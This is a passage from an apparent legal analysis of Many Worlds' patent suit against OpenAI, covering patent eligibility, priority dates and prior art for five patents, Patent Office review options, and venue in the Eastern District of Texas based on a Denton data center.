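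The '388 claim's eligibility depends in large part on whether it explains how the setting changes the selection of words. Courts are skeptical of claims that describe a desired result without saying how to achieve it, as a claim to "selecting words according to a user's setting" would. Including the temperature formula would make the claim more specific, but would also let OpenAI argue that the claim is directed to mathematics.

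A claim that uses a formula can still be eligible for a patent. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a process that used a well-known equation to decide when to open a rubber-molding press. But that process produced cured rubber, while courts are more likely to treat the text produced by the '388 process as just information. Examiners do find some claims in this area eligible, such as another applicant's amended claims to a conversational AI system in a 2026 record on Prosecution Insights.

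### Does the combination add an inventive concept?

If the judge finds a claim abstract, Many Worlds will fall back on its second argument, that an ordered combination can save the claim. That idea comes from *Alice*, and *BASCOM v. AT&T* (2016) shows how it can work. BASCOM's patent covered filtering objectionable websites, which the Federal Circuit considered an abstract idea. Users could easily disable filters on their own computers, while a single filter on a central server treated everyone alike. BASCOM put the filter on the internet provider's server but let each user have individual settings. The court held that this arrangement could be unconventional even though every component was conventional.

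The '603 patent doesn't seem to have an arrangement like this. The software has to embed the content and the query before comparing them, and compare them before selecting the best match. This order follows from the idea of searching by vector, so it adds little to that idea. The Federal Circuit held in *BSG Tech v. BuySeasons* (2018) that the abstract idea itself can't supply the inventive concept, however new it is. If vector comparison is the abstract idea, Many Worlds must find something inventive in what remains, which appears to be ordinary computers and unspecified neural networks.

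The neural networks are its best candidate. Elastic's *Introduction to vector search*, a blog post by a company that sells search software, traces vector search research back to the mid-1960s. But early researchers built vectors largely by counting words, so their work doesn't prove that neural embeddings were routine when the inventors applied for their patents. IPWatchdog reports that the complaint traces the patents to applications filed as early as March 29, 2011. Using neural networks this way was much less common then than in 2024, when ManyWorlds, Inc.'s '603 application became public. Many Worlds can use the earlier date only if the inventors described the method then.

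Many Worlds has a better second argument for the '388 patent because the patent's elements don't depend on one another. Software can choose words at random without retrieving anything, and it can retrieve a document without letting anyone adjust the randomness. OpenAI could respond that the patent just puts two ordinary features together, since temperature, the setting that controls randomness, works the same way with or without a retrieved document. Many Worlds would need to explain what the two features achieve together. It could argue that a high temperature makes text more likely to go off topic, and that basing the theme on a retrieved document keeps the text relevant. That interaction would help Many Worlds if the patent describes it, or if Many Worlds can show that a skilled reader would have recognized it.

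*Weisner v. Google* (2022) shows how much such details matter. The Federal Circuit held that Weisner's four patents on recording the places a person had visited were all directed to abstract ideas. Two failed the second step because they covered little more than keeping a digital travel log. The other two used the log to improve search results in a particular way. For example, if Ana and Ben had been to some of the same places, the system could rank restaurants Ben had visited higher when Ana searched for one.

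The majority held that this was specific enough to survive a motion to dismiss, though one judge would have rejected all four patents. The surviving method resembles the collaborative filtering that Many Worlds criticizes, but Many Worlds can still use the decision to argue that personalized search is eligible when a claim specifies exactly how behavior changes the results. That argument could help the '742 patent if its issued claims specify how the system uses behavior within a neighborhood. The original eighth claim required only a recommendation "in accordance with" an inference from behavior, which is closer to the patents Weisner lost.

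### Can OpenAI win on an early motion?

Eligibility is ultimately a legal question, so a judge can decide it before the parties exchange evidence. But it sometimes depends on facts. In *Berkheimer v. HP* (2018), the Federal Circuit held that it is a question of fact whether a claim's elements were "well-understood, routine, and conventional" to a skilled person at the time of the patent. A technique is not conventional just because someone had used it before. For example, a method described in one obscure thesis could defeat a claim's novelty without being conventional.

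Berkheimer's patent covered breaking documents into parts and storing each repeated part, such as a company logo, only once. Changing the stored logo would change it in every document. The court invalidated the broadest disputed claim because it didn't require this storage method. It sent back several narrower claims that did require it, because the patent described the method as unconventional and HP hadn't proved otherwise.

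Later in 2018, in *Aatrix v. Green Shades*, the Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning to motions to dismiss. A judge must accept a plausible and specific allegation that a claimed combination was unconventional. Many Worlds therefore had good reason to describe the shortcomings of older recommenders at length in its complaint. To defeat an early motion, it should also have alleged facts about each claimed combination, such as how search engines worked in 2011 and why engineers would not have combined these elements.

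Berkheimer doesn't help a patent owner if the only unconventional thing in a claim is the abstract idea. Recentive lost on a motion to dismiss, and Greenberg Traurig's *Machine Learning Patents Ineligible in Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp.* notes that the trial court refused to let the company amend its complaint because no amendment could have helped. MITII also lost its suit against OpenAI on a motion to dismiss. Dental Monitoring's patents lasted until summary judgment, when the judge could consider evidence.

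The number of claims may also slow OpenAI down. Judges often analyze one representative claim and apply the result to the rest, but the patent owner can object that other claims differ in important ways. Berkheimer's narrower claims survived this way. OpenAI will want a ruling on every claim that Many Worlds might assert, including dependent claims that specify how a neighborhood's scope changes or how the software generates text.

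A judge in Marshall could reasonably postpone deciding eligibility until after claim construction, since the meaning of "fuzzy network" affects whether the '742 patent covers a specific data structure. OpenAI could still raise the defense at summary judgment, after discovery had shown what was conventional, or at trial, but it would have to pay for more of the lawsuit first.

### Why the Patent Office's approval isn't final

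A Patent Office examiner reviewed each of these patents before it was granted. Granted patents are presumed valid, which makes it harder for OpenAI to prove disputed facts, but the presumption doesn't decide legal questions. OpenAI also had no part in the examination, which usually involves only the applicant and an examiner with limited time. The Federal Circuit said in *Cleveland Clinic v. True Health* (2019) that the Patent Office's eligibility guidance does not bind the court.

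The timing further weakens the examiners' approval as evidence that the inventions are eligible. The Patent Office granted the '742 patent in March 2014, three months before the Supreme Court decided Alice. It granted the '603 and '388 patents in May 2025, less than five weeks after Recentive. The Patent Office normally approves claims several weeks before it grants a patent, so the examiners had probably finished their work before that ruling.

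Patent Office policy has since moved in the opposite direction from the Federal Circuit. In August 2025, the Office reminded examiners not to treat a process as mental if a human mind can't practically perform it, and to reject a claim only when it is more likely than not ineligible. The next month, a panel that included the Office's director, John Squires, decided *Ex parte Desjardins*.

Google DeepMind's Desjardins application concerned neural networks that forget an old task when they learn a new one. The claimed method estimated how important each parameter was to the first task, then discouraged large changes to the important ones during training on the second. An appeal board had rejected the claims as mathematics. The director's panel reversed that rejection, relying on Enfish, because the method improved how the model itself learned. The Office made the decision precedential in November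 2025 and in December told examiners to follow it.

Many Worlds can cite the warning in Desjardins against excluding AI inventions as a category, but the facts of that case are less helpful. DeepMind claimed a better way to train a neural network, while the '603 patent reportedly uses neural networks to embed text without describing any improvement to them. This difference matters even under the Patent Office's current policy, so a court could agree with Desjardins and still find the '603 patent ineligible.

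In 2025, Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons reintroduced the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would replace the courts' exceptions to patent eligibility with a shorter list written by Congress. Supporters say the current test is unpredictable and discourages investment. Opponents fear the bill would revive vague software patents. Alice still governed when Many Worlds sued in August 2026, so its complaint had to argue for eligibility under that decision.

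### Which patents are most exposed?

| Patent | OpenAI's likely description | Many Worlds' best response | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| '433 | Recommending things that match a person's interests | It combines content and behavior in a specific way | Very high |
| '202 | Choosing words to suit the reader | It applies particular values and rules to each message | High |
| '603 | Comparing lists of numbers | It improves how a computer finds stored data | High |
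| '742 | Personalizing recommendations | A fuzzy network is a new data structure | Fairly high |
| '388 | Making a message more or less predictable | It controls a specific step in text generation | Moderate |

These ratings depend on how IPWatchdog describes the claims, and a detailed limitation in an issued claim could change them. As described, the '433 patent is the closest to inventions that courts have already rejected. It scores content for relevance, infers which topics interest a person, and makes a recommendation, much as a good bookseller does. Combining content with behavior may not be enough to make the patent eligible. In *I/P Engine v. AOL* (2014), where the patents combined an item's content with feedback from other users, Judge Haldane Mayer wrote separately that the claims were ineligible under *Alice*. The majority invalidated them as obvious and didn't decide whether they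 were eligible.

The '202 patent has a similar problem, since people routinely adapt their words to a listener's interests and expertise. Its abstract also leaves the choice of statistical method open, and OpenAI will compare this to Recentive's list of suitable techniques. Many Worlds could rely on McRO because the claim apparently requires syntactical rules. But McRO's rules were specific. To prove infringement, Many Worlds may need "rules" to include any pattern a language model has learned, and that broad a reading would make the '202 patent less like McRO's.

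The '388 patent looks most likely to survive an eligibility challenge because it reportedly combines a user's setting, a particular way of selecting words and a theme from retrieved content. Those details also give OpenAI more ways to avoid infringement. The '603 patent seems to describe OpenAI's file search well, but it is more vulnerable on eligibility because it seems to claim little beyond the basic method of vector search. If OpenAI defeated only the '603 patent on an early motion, Many Worlds would lose its strongest infringement claim and have to continue with patents that are harder to match to OpenAI's products.

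## Were the inventions new, and from what date?

The '603 patent looks like Many Worlds' best infringement claim, but it may be the easiest of the five to invalidate. By 2006, researchers had published a search method very close to the one the patent reportedly claims, and Many Worlds dates its inventions to 2011 at the earliest. The date matters much more for the '388 patent. If its claims date only from 2024, OpenAI can use its own earlier products against them, but if they date from 2011, it has to combine several pieces of older work.

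### Novelty, obviousness and priority

A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier document or product contains all of its limitations. In the recipe example, the claim would lack novelty if one earlier website had scored recipes for spiciness and sent each visitor the recipe closest to the number they typed.

A claim can also fail because it was obvious, and a challenger may combine several sources to show this. Suppose one old website scored recipes for spiciness, and another sent wine drinkers the bottle whose sweetness was closest to a number they had typed in. Neither site did everything in the claim, but an ordinary programmer might easily have combined them. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court held that combining familiar elements is likely to be obvious if the result is predictable.

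An examiner's report on Prosecution Insights lists the questions behind this test: what the prior art contained, how it differed from the claim, how skilled an ordinary person in the field was, and whether objective evidence, such as commercial success, suggests that the claim was obvious or not. In that case, the examiner rejected claims to a conversational system by combining two earlier patent applications.

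A claim's novelty is judged as of its priority date. That is normally the day the applicant filed, but a claim can use the date of an earlier application. Inventors often start with a provisional application, which the Patent Office doesn't examine. They then have a year to file a full application and keep the provisional's date. Later they may file a continuation, which adds new claims based on the earlier description and keeps its date. A continuation-in-part also adds new description, and any claim that relies on the addition gets only the date the continuation-in-part was filed.

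Claiming an early filing date makes a patent expire sooner. Utility patents, the kind in this suit, last 20 years from filing, as American University Law Review's *Patent Law Memo Volume 75* (2025) explains. A continuation's 20 years run from the earliest ordinary application it cites. If the '603 patent cites one from October 2011, it will expire around October 2031, less than seven years after it issued. It would still expire then even if a judge decided that its claims weren't entitled to the early date.

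### The chain back to 2011

According to IPWatchdog, the March 29, 2011 date in the complaint is the filing date of a provisional application. The inventors' serendipity patent, which Many Worlds is not asserting, lists three provisionals from that year. Flinn and Moneypenny filed one about discovering expertise on March 29, one about the learning layer on June 12, and one about serendipitous recommendations on August 1. The '742 application cites the same three.

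One passage in the serendipity patent dates the first provisional to March 2010. That must be a mistake, because the front page gives 2011, and a provisional from March 2010 would have expired before the inventors filed their ordinary applications in October 2011.

A patent claim gets the filing date of a provisional application only if the provisional describes the claimed invention, as the Federal Circuit held in *New Railhead v. Vermeer* (2002). The March provisional may be mostly about finding experts in an organization, so claims about adjustable text might date from August or October.

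| Patent | Known dates of the application | Issue date | Claims written after ChatGPT's release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| '742 | Filing: October 2011 | March 18, 2014 | No |
| '433 | Not established | September 23, 2014 | No |
| '202 | Filing: August 27, 2016. Publication: December 15, 2016 | June 30, 2020 | No |
| '603 | Publication: October 31, 2024 | May 13, 2025 | Almost certainly |
| '388 | Publication: October 24, 2024 | May 20, 2025 | Almost certainly |

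The 2024 dates come from Trea. The Patent Office usually publishes a continuation a few months after receiving it, so ManyWorlds, Inc. probably filed the '603 and '388 applications in mid-2024. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Other applications must fill gaps in the chain. An applicant must file a continuation while the application before it is still pending. The '742 and '433 patents had both issued by September 2014, so neither can be the immediate parent of the '202 application, which ManyWorlds, Inc. filed in August 2016. The '202 patent issued in 2020, so it can't be the immediate parent of applications filed in 2024. Trea lists several other ManyWorlds applications from the years between, including one on "temporally sequenced" recommendations that the Patent Office published in May 2023. The listing doesn't show which of them belong to the chain.

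A link in the chain can be an application that never became a patent. USPTO's *US 12,393,880 B1* (2025), the official record of one of the inventors' attention patents outside this suit, lists an August 2015 application that they abandoned. An abandoned application doesn't break the chain if the applicant filed the next one before abandoning it. If Many Worlds can't show an unbroken chain, its newer patents can't get a date from before the gap.

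The same record mentions a terminal disclaimer. Applicants file one to overcome an objection that their new claims are only obvious variations on claims they already have. The new patent then expires no later than the old one, and its owner can enforce it only while owning both. Many Worlds can't enforce the '603 or '388 patent if a disclaimer ties it to a patent that someone else now owns. OpenAI should check this early, since at least five other companies have owned patents by the same inventors.

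### Does the 2011 description support the newer claims?

Even an unbroken chain doesn't guarantee the early date. In *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that a description must show that the inventors possessed what they claim. Ariad had claimed ways of reducing the activity of a protein in cells and suggested three kinds of molecule that might do it. The court invalidated the claims because the description offered little more than a plan for finding such molecules.

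In *Lockwood v. American Airlines* (1997), the court required every application in the chain to describe the claimed invention itself. It is not enough that the old text would have made the new claim obvious.

The serendipity patent's text, which dates from October 7, 2011, is a good guide to what Many Worlds can rely on. The '603 and '388 patents probably share much of that text, judging by their inventors and the date of the first provisional application, though ManyWorlds, Inc. may have added material later.

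#### Vectors and neural networks

The 2011 text contains many of the ingredients of the '603 claim. The system it describes can build a "multi-dimensional mathematical construct or space" from affinity vectors, with a topic for each dimension, and calculate distances between objects in it. It can also compare vectors by cosine similarity, the measure Many Worlds says OpenAI uses.

One example in the text uses counts of how often five subjects appear in each folder of a document system. Folder F1 has the counts (2, 1, 1, 0, 0) and folder F2 has (1, 1, 0, 0, 1), so their cosine similarity is about 0.71. The system can use this score to adjust the strength of the link between the two folders' topics.

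The inventors mentioned neural networks for a different purpose. The system can create topics and links automatically by matching the information inside documents, and it can use "neural network techniques" to do this. Users can also get recommendations by searching, but the text describes a search term as a word, phrase or question, and says that words and phrases are matched against documents. The numbers in the folder example are counts of subjects, not the output of a neural network.

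Many Worlds will argue that a skilled reader in 2011 would have seen these as parts of one system. It can point to a passage where the system takes a set of subjects from one program and finds the stored item that fits them best, much as a search engine answers a query. OpenAI can respond that the matching in this passage relies on how rare each subject is and doesn't use a neural network to put the subjects and the stored item into a shared space.

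In *Novozymes v. DuPont* (2013), the Federal Circuit required an old description to disclose the claimed combination as a whole. The patent owner could not support the claim by collecting its elements from different parts of the description. OpenAI has the better argument about the '603 patent's date unless another part of the 2011 specification describes neural networks that turn both queries and stored content into comparable vectors.

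#### Adjustable randomness

The 2011 text supports the '388 patent, the serendipity patent, more strongly because it describes a recommender that lets users adjust how surprising the suggestions are. The patent claims recommendations that follow a probability distribution and a setting that influences how the system applies it. One claim specifies a Lévy walk, a pattern of many short steps with an occasional long jump. With this pattern, an engineer who reads about pumps would mostly get articles about pumps and valves, and occasionally one on an unrelated subject such as beekeeping.

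According to the abstract, Flinn and Moneypenny's system can also explain a recommendation using phrases that depend on the serendipity level. It might use "You will probably like this" at a low setting and "This may surprise you" at a high one.

The 2011 disclosure therefore includes user control, probability and word choice. But the '388 claim reportedly requires generating text one element at a time, with each element conditioned on the last. These passages describe picking a ready-made phrase, so Many Worlds needs to find this sequential generation elsewhere in the 2011 text or in a later application in the chain. The inventors' *Streams of Attention* application, published in 2016, dealt with "syntactical elements", so a mid-2010s date is possible if the '388 patent builds on similar material.

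#### The cost of a broad reading

Many Worlds will want a broad reading of its claims to cover ChatGPT, but *PowerOasis v. T-Mobile* (2008) shows that a patent owner can lose its earlier date by arguing for one. PowerOasis had described vending machines that sold internet access, with the customer's controls on the machine. It later argued that its claims covered T-Mobile's Wi-Fi service, where customers used their own laptops. The Federal Circuit held that the original description didn't support claims that broad. The claims were therefore dated to 2000 instead of 1997, and a network that had started operating in between made them invalid.

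If "theme" in the '388 patent means whatever a language model writes about after reading a retrieved passage, the 2011 text must describe something that broad for the claim to keep its date. If a judge limits the claim to recommendations and explanations, it might keep its date, but ordinary API requests would probably no longer infringe.

### What already existed in 2011

Most of the reported '603 claim is decades old. In 1975, Gerard Salton and colleagues described representing documents and queries as vectors, with a number for each word or index term. In 1990, Scott Deerwester and colleagues published latent semantic indexing, which compresses such vectors so that texts on the same subject end up close together even if they use different words. The method places the query in the same space and ranks documents by their cosine similarity to it.

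Their small example had nine titles, five about how people use computers and four about the mathematics of graphs. All five computer titles and none of the mathematical ones scored above 0.9 for the query "human computer interaction", even though two of the computer titles shared no words with it.

In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov used a neural network to find similar documents. They trained it to compress each of several hundred thousand news stories into a code of ten numbers. They then used one story as a query and retrieved the others with the most similar codes, measured by cosine. This worked better than latent semantic indexing (also called latent semantic analysis), which doesn't use a neural network.

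If IPWatchdog's summary includes every limitation, the '603 claim was probably obvious by March 2011. Many Worlds could object that the researchers' query was a whole news story instead of something a user typed, and that they were running a test rather than returning documents to anyone, but these differences are small. The 1990 method already handled typed queries, and the 2006 paper compared the two methods directly, which gave engineers a reason to combine them.

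Patent filings support the same conclusion. *Construction, manipulation, and comparison of a multi-dimensional semantic space*, a US patent from 2006, compares words by the angle between their vectors. It puts "man" and "woman" about 7 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of roughly 0.99) and "dust" and "woman" about 48 degrees apart (roughly 0.67). The application *System and Method for a Vector-Space Search Engine* became public in 2011. If it was a US application, it could count as prior art from its filing date, even if the Patent Office published it after March 29.

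#### The '388 patent

Older work covers the parts of the '388 claim separately. In 1948, Claude Shannon generated English-like text by choosing each word according to how often it followed the one before. In 1985, David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski used a temperature to control how random the decisions were in a Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. In 2000, Alice Oh and Alexander Rudnicky built a travel-booking system that chose its words at random, using probabilities learned from the speech of human travel agents. It had a separate model for each kind of reply.

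Adjustable serendipity wasn't new either. In *System, method and article of manufacture for making serendipity-weighted recommendations*, Bieganski, Konstan and Riedl (2001) patented a recommender that changed its suggestions according to a "serendipity function". The first claim, reproduced in RPX's listing of the patent, starts with what one user likes and how popular each item is with everyone. The system calculates control values from that popularity and combines them with the ordinary recommendations. It could presumably give less weight to a bestseller the user already knows about.

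OpenAI would argue that it would have been predictable to add a temperature control to the travel system and to choose the subject of a reply by vector search. Many Worlds can answer that these ideas come from four lines of research, and that only someone who had already seen ChatGPT would think to combine them. A jury could accept either argument, so the '388 patent is much safer than the '603 patent if both keep the 2011 date.

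#### The other three patents

A large body of work older than the '433 patent describes recommenders that combined content with behavior. In 1997, Marko Balabanović and Yoav Shoham described Fab, a web recommender that represented pages as vectors of words. It learned a similar vector for each user from the pages the user rated, and also recommended pages that people with similar profiles had liked. Robin Burke published a survey of such hybrid recommenders in 2002. Even the patents that the Federal Circuit found obvious in *I/P Engine* dated from 1998. Many Worlds therefore needs to point to something more specific in the '433 claim, perhaps its method of inferring a user's interest topic by topic.

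The inventors' own work is part of the problem for the '742 patent. Patent Leaderboard lists their patent on an "adaptive fuzzy network system", issued in April 2009. A ManyWorlds application, *Influence-based Social Network Advertising* (2009), also describes an adaptive recommender whose structure can be a fuzzy network. Under the law that applied in 2011, inventors couldn't patent something that had been public for more than a year before the filing date, even if they had published it themselves. Fuzzy networks and recommendations based on behavior were therefore prior art, so the most likely new element is the control over a neighborhood's scope.

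To show that its patents cover OpenAI's products, Many Worlds argues that a relevance threshold can set the scope of a neighborhood. That argument makes the patents harder to defend as new, because Deerwester and colleagues' 0.9 cutoff also marked off the documents near a query. If a vector index with a threshold is a fuzzy network with a neighborhood, researchers had one in 1990. Adding what the system knows about the user then looks like a short step after Fab.

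The '202 patent may be somewhat safer. In 2004, Marilyn Walker and colleagues described a system that recommended New York restaurants in sentences tailored to the user. It gave each user numerical weights for qualities such as price and food, used those weights to choose which facts to mention, and wrote the sentences using linguistic rules. But it got the weights by asking users questions, while the system in the '202 patent infers them from behavior. OpenAI would have to show that this change was obvious.

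Flinn's 2010 book, *The Learning Layer*, might also count as prior art. It matters for a claim dated March 29, 2011 only if it came out before March 29, 2010, but anything in it counts against a claim that the inventors first described in October 2011 if the book came out before October 2010.

### If the newer claims lose their early date

If the '603 claim gets a later date, much more prior art becomes available. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, a fast way to learn word embeddings with a simple neural network. The same year, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues trained networks that placed search queries and web pages in a shared space and ranked the pages by cosine similarity, which is almost exactly what Many Worlds says the '603 patent covers.

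Other companies were working on the same problem. In *Combined term and vector proximity text search*, Speer and Nathan (2014) described converting a search query into a vector in the same space as the documents. They combined this with a search for particular terms, much as OpenAI's hybrid search does.

The '388 claim is just as weak if it dates from 2024. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation. Their system embedded a question, used the embedding to find relevant passages among millions from Wikipedia, and generated an answer one token at a time. OpenAI also began letting developers set a temperature in 2020, and began offering them a retrieval tool in November 2023.

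OpenAI's own products would then count as prior art. The Supreme Court stated the principle in *Peters v. Active* (1889): "That which infringes, if later, would anticipate, if earlier." Many Worlds can't easily argue that OpenAI's file search has every limitation of the '603 claim and also deny that the same search, on sale before the claim's date, made the claim invalid. Current law excuses some disclosures made in the year before filing, but mainly the inventors' own.

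With a date in the mid-2010s, the work by Mikolov and Huang would still count against the '603 claim, but the '388 claim would predate retrieval-augmented generation and all of OpenAI's products. Many Worlds might then be able to save the '388 claim without proving that the 2011 text describes everything in it.

The inventors' old application can also become prior art against their new claims. The Patent Office published the serendipity application on October 4, 2012, and another from the same family, by Flinn and Moneypenny, in July 2014. In *Tronzo v. Biomet* (1998), an inventor had described an artificial hip socket with a conical cup and later claimed cups of any shape. The Federal Circuit held that the original description didn't support the broader claims, and that an earlier publication of the conical design made them invalid. One example can be enough to show that a broad category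 isn't new, even if it doesn't show that the inventor had invented the whole category.

### Is it too late to claim what ChatGPT does?

In *Kingsdown v. Hollister* (1988), the Federal Circuit confirmed that it is lawful to write new claims after seeing a competitor's product. Defenders of this practice usually argue that inventors can't predict which parts of an invention will become valuable, and that competitors can read the published description and see what the inventor might claim later.

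OpenAI could still raise prosecution laches, a defense against patent owners whose unreasonable delay at the Patent Office harmed others. *Sonos v. Google* (2025) makes this harder. Sonos filed its first application on grouping wireless speakers in 2006 but didn't claim overlapping speaker groups until 2019, when Google was already selling products with that feature. The trial judge refused to enforce the patents.

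The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in August 2025 because Google hadn't proved that the delay harmed it. A Sonos application describing the feature had been public since 2013, and Google had no evidence that it had invested in the feature before then.

OpenAI has a weaker laches argument than Google had. ManyWorlds' 2011 text became public in 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded. If that text describes the claimed inventions, OpenAI can't argue that it invested before anyone could have known about them. If it doesn't, OpenAI can challenge the claims' date directly and has little need for laches.

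### Where OpenAI can challenge the patents

In court, OpenAI can argue that the patents are invalid on any legal ground, but must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011) that this standard applies even to prior art that the examiner never saw, although a jury may find that prior art more persuasive. If OpenAI produces prior art from before 2024, Many Worlds must offer evidence that its newer claims are entitled to an earlier date.

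The Patent Office offers an alternative called inter partes review, in which a panel of administrative judges reconsiders a granted patent. Challengers only have to show that a claim is more likely than not invalid, but they can argue only that it isn't new or is obvious, based on patents and printed publications. The panel therefore wouldn't consider whether vector search is an abstract idea, or invalidate a claim for lacking a written description. OpenAI could still argue that the 2011 text doesn't support the claim, which would let it use Huang's 2013 paper.

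OpenAI has a year from the formal delivery of the complaint to ask for a review, so its deadline is the end of August 2027 at the earliest. IPWatchdog mentions no petition against any of the five patents. If the Patent Office agrees to a review, it normally has to finish within a year. A challenger that loses can't use in court any argument that it raised, or reasonably could have raised, in the review.

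Getting a review has become much harder. The Patent Office granted about two-thirds of petitions in the 2024 fiscal year, but the rate fell sharply in 2025 as the Office turned down more petitions for reasons unrelated to their merits. One common reason is that a court will probably decide the same questions first. In October 2025, the Office's director took over from panels of judges in deciding whether to grant each review. That month, the Office also proposed rules that would make challengers give up their novelty and obviousness arguments in court.

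A patent's age also affects whether the Office will review it. In *iRhythm v. Welch Allyn* (2025), the Office refused to review older patents because their owner had "settled expectations" about them, and later decisions treated six years as a rough dividing line. The '742, '433 and '202 patents were more than six years old when Many Worlds sued. The '603 and '388 patents, which have the most doubtful dates, were not, so OpenAI has a better chance of getting those two reviewed. In a review of the '603 patent, it could rely entirely on published papers.

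Another procedure, post-grant review, would have allowed OpenAI to raise eligibility and written description as well. It is available only for patents with a claim dated March 2013 or later, and only within nine months after a patent issues. That period ended in February 2026 for both of the newer patents, six months before Many Worlds sued.

OpenAI can also request an ex parte reexamination, in which examiners reconsider a patent against earlier patents and publications. There is no one-year deadline, and the Office has historically granted more than nine requests in ten. But OpenAI would have little say after making the request, and Many Worlds could narrow its claims in response. A narrower '603 claim might survive the older research, but Many Worlds generally couldn't collect damages under it for anything OpenAI did before the change.

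## Does the case belong in the Eastern District of Texas?

Before a judge considers whether the patents are valid, OpenAI can argue that Many Worlds sued in the wrong court, and that argument looks strong on the public evidence. Many Worlds relies on a data center in Denton County where OpenAI appears to rent computing capacity from another company. The Federal Circuit generally requires an employee or agent of the defendant who regularly does the defendant's business in the district, so equipment alone is usually not enough.

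### Why patent owners choose this court

Patent owners filed 1,245 new infringement cases in the Eastern District in 2025, nearly double the number two years earlier and more than the Western District of Texas and Delaware combined, according to Finnegan's *East Texas Reclaims Its Patent Crown* (2026). Judge Rodney Gilstrap in Marshall received nearly 800 new patent cases in 2024, more than six times as many as the next judge, according to LexisNexis' *Lex Machina 2025 Patent Litigation Report Shows 22% Surge in Filings*. *Why IPR Slowdown Has Not Led To More Patent Litigation* (Phillips, O'Brien and Chagnon, 2026) found fewer new patent complaints nationally in the first months of 2026 than a year before.

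Speed is a large part of the court's appeal to plaintiffs. The reference page *Eastern District of Texas* traces the court's rise to judges who set firm trial dates and refused to pause cases for parallel proceedings. They also adopted local rules that made both sides commit to their theories early. Patent cases there have usually reached trial in about two years. Bloomberg Law's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value* reports that defendants in a fast court are also less certain to get a Patent Office review.

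The Eastern District's popularity may now be slowing it down. Many plaintiffs used to prefer the Western District, where Judge Alan Albright handled 77% of the patent cases in 2022. According to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026), they left after that court began spreading the cases among its judges, and many went to the Eastern District. Charles Baker, a Houston patent litigator quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026), says a trial date there used to be reliable but "there's a lot of uncertainty now".

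The Eastern District also produced the bulk of 2025's high-dollar patent verdicts, according to RPX's *East Texas, Still in First Place, Saw Bulk of 2025’s High-Dollar Verdicts* (2026). A court with so many patent cases would produce many of the large verdicts even if its juries didn't favor patent owners. In older RPX figures, reported in Managing IP's *Plaintiffs favoured in 60% of US patent case jury verdicts since 2013*, patent owners won 60% of jury verdicts nationwide but only half of those in the Eastern District.

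### Where a patent owner may sue

Congress gave patent cases their own venue rule, which is narrower than the one for most lawsuits. A patent owner may sue in a district where the defendant "resides", or in one where the defendant has infringed and has a "regular and established place of business".

In *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a US corporation resides only in the state where it is incorporated. Until then, patent owners could sue a large company almost anywhere it sold products. Finnegan reports that the Eastern District's share of patent cases fell from more than 40% to 10% within a few years of the decision. The share later recovered, partly because many companies have real operations in the district, which includes the northern suburbs of Dallas.

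OpenAI OpCo is a Delaware limited liability company. The Supreme Court left open how the rule applies to companies that aren't corporations, but lower courts have generally treated them like corporations. Many Worlds therefore needs to show that OpenAI OpCo has a regular and established place of business in the Eastern District. The infringement requirement should be easier to meet, because people in the district use ChatGPT and judges don't decide whether a defendant actually infringed when they settle venue. Under *In re ZTE* (2018), the plaintiff has the burden of showing that venue is proper.

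### Who owns the Denton data center?

According to IPWatchdog, Many Worlds alleges that OpenAI has a place of business at an AI data-center campus in Denton County. Many Worlds says the campus has a capacity of about 394 megawatts and that more than 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models) there were in use for OpenAI by the end of 2025. It also alleges that OpenAI has exclusive use of dedicated capacity at the campus under contracts worth about $22.4 billion in total.

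OpenAI doesn't appear to own any part of the campus. The City of Denton agreed to lease 78.85 acres near a gas power plant to Core Scientific, a data-center company, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Core Scientific plans to upgrade Denton, Texas data center*. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024), a state construction record, lists a $635 million project to convert Core Scientific's bitcoin-mining buildings in Denton into data centers and indicates that no tenant funded it.

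Core Scientific leases out the converted space. Its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) says that it operates its data centers and has leased about 590 megawatts of capacity, across several sites, to CoreWeave, which fills such buildings with AI chips and sells the use of them. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) lists CoreWeave as the owner of the Denton chips and OpenAI as their "likely" user. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) relays a report, based on internal company messages, that CoreWeave had more than 16,000 GPUs online at Denton, in a facility that Core Scientific was converting for OpenAI's work. OpenAI therefore probably buys the use of the chips from CoreWeave, which leases the space from Core Scientific.

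Many Worlds' figure of 394 megawatts for the Denton campus may include cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment there had 262 megawatts of power in August 2026. Core Scientific reports about 1,400 megawatts of utility power across all its sites, of which customers can lease about 920. At the same ratio, 394 megawatts would leave about 259 for customers, close to the 260 that Epoch AI says CoreWeave has under contract at Denton. Only about 67 megawatts of this capacity were running at the end of 2025.

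According to CoreWeave (2025), the $22.4 billion is the maximum value of all its agreements with OpenAI, not the amount spent at Denton. The agreements are worth up to $11.9 billion from March 2025, $4 billion from May and $6.5 billion from September. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Denton data center, including chips, at $9.9 billion. Many Worlds may not have claimed that the full $22.4 billion was for Denton, since IPWatchdog calls the figure an "aggregate commitment".

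For venue, whether the Denton campus is OpenAI's place of business depends on who controls it and who works there, not on its size.

### Is it OpenAI's place?

The basic test comes from *In re Cray* (2017). Raytheon had sued the supercomputer maker Cray in the Eastern District, where Cray had no office but one employee made substantial sales from home. The Federal Circuit held that there must be a physical place in the district, that it must be a regular and established place of business, and that it must be the defendant's. *Federal Circuit Provides Much Needed Patent Venue Guidance Post TC Heartland*, by Fenwick, which represented Cray, explains that the employee's home didn't qualify because Cray didn't own it, hadn't chosen its location and didn't require the employee to live there.

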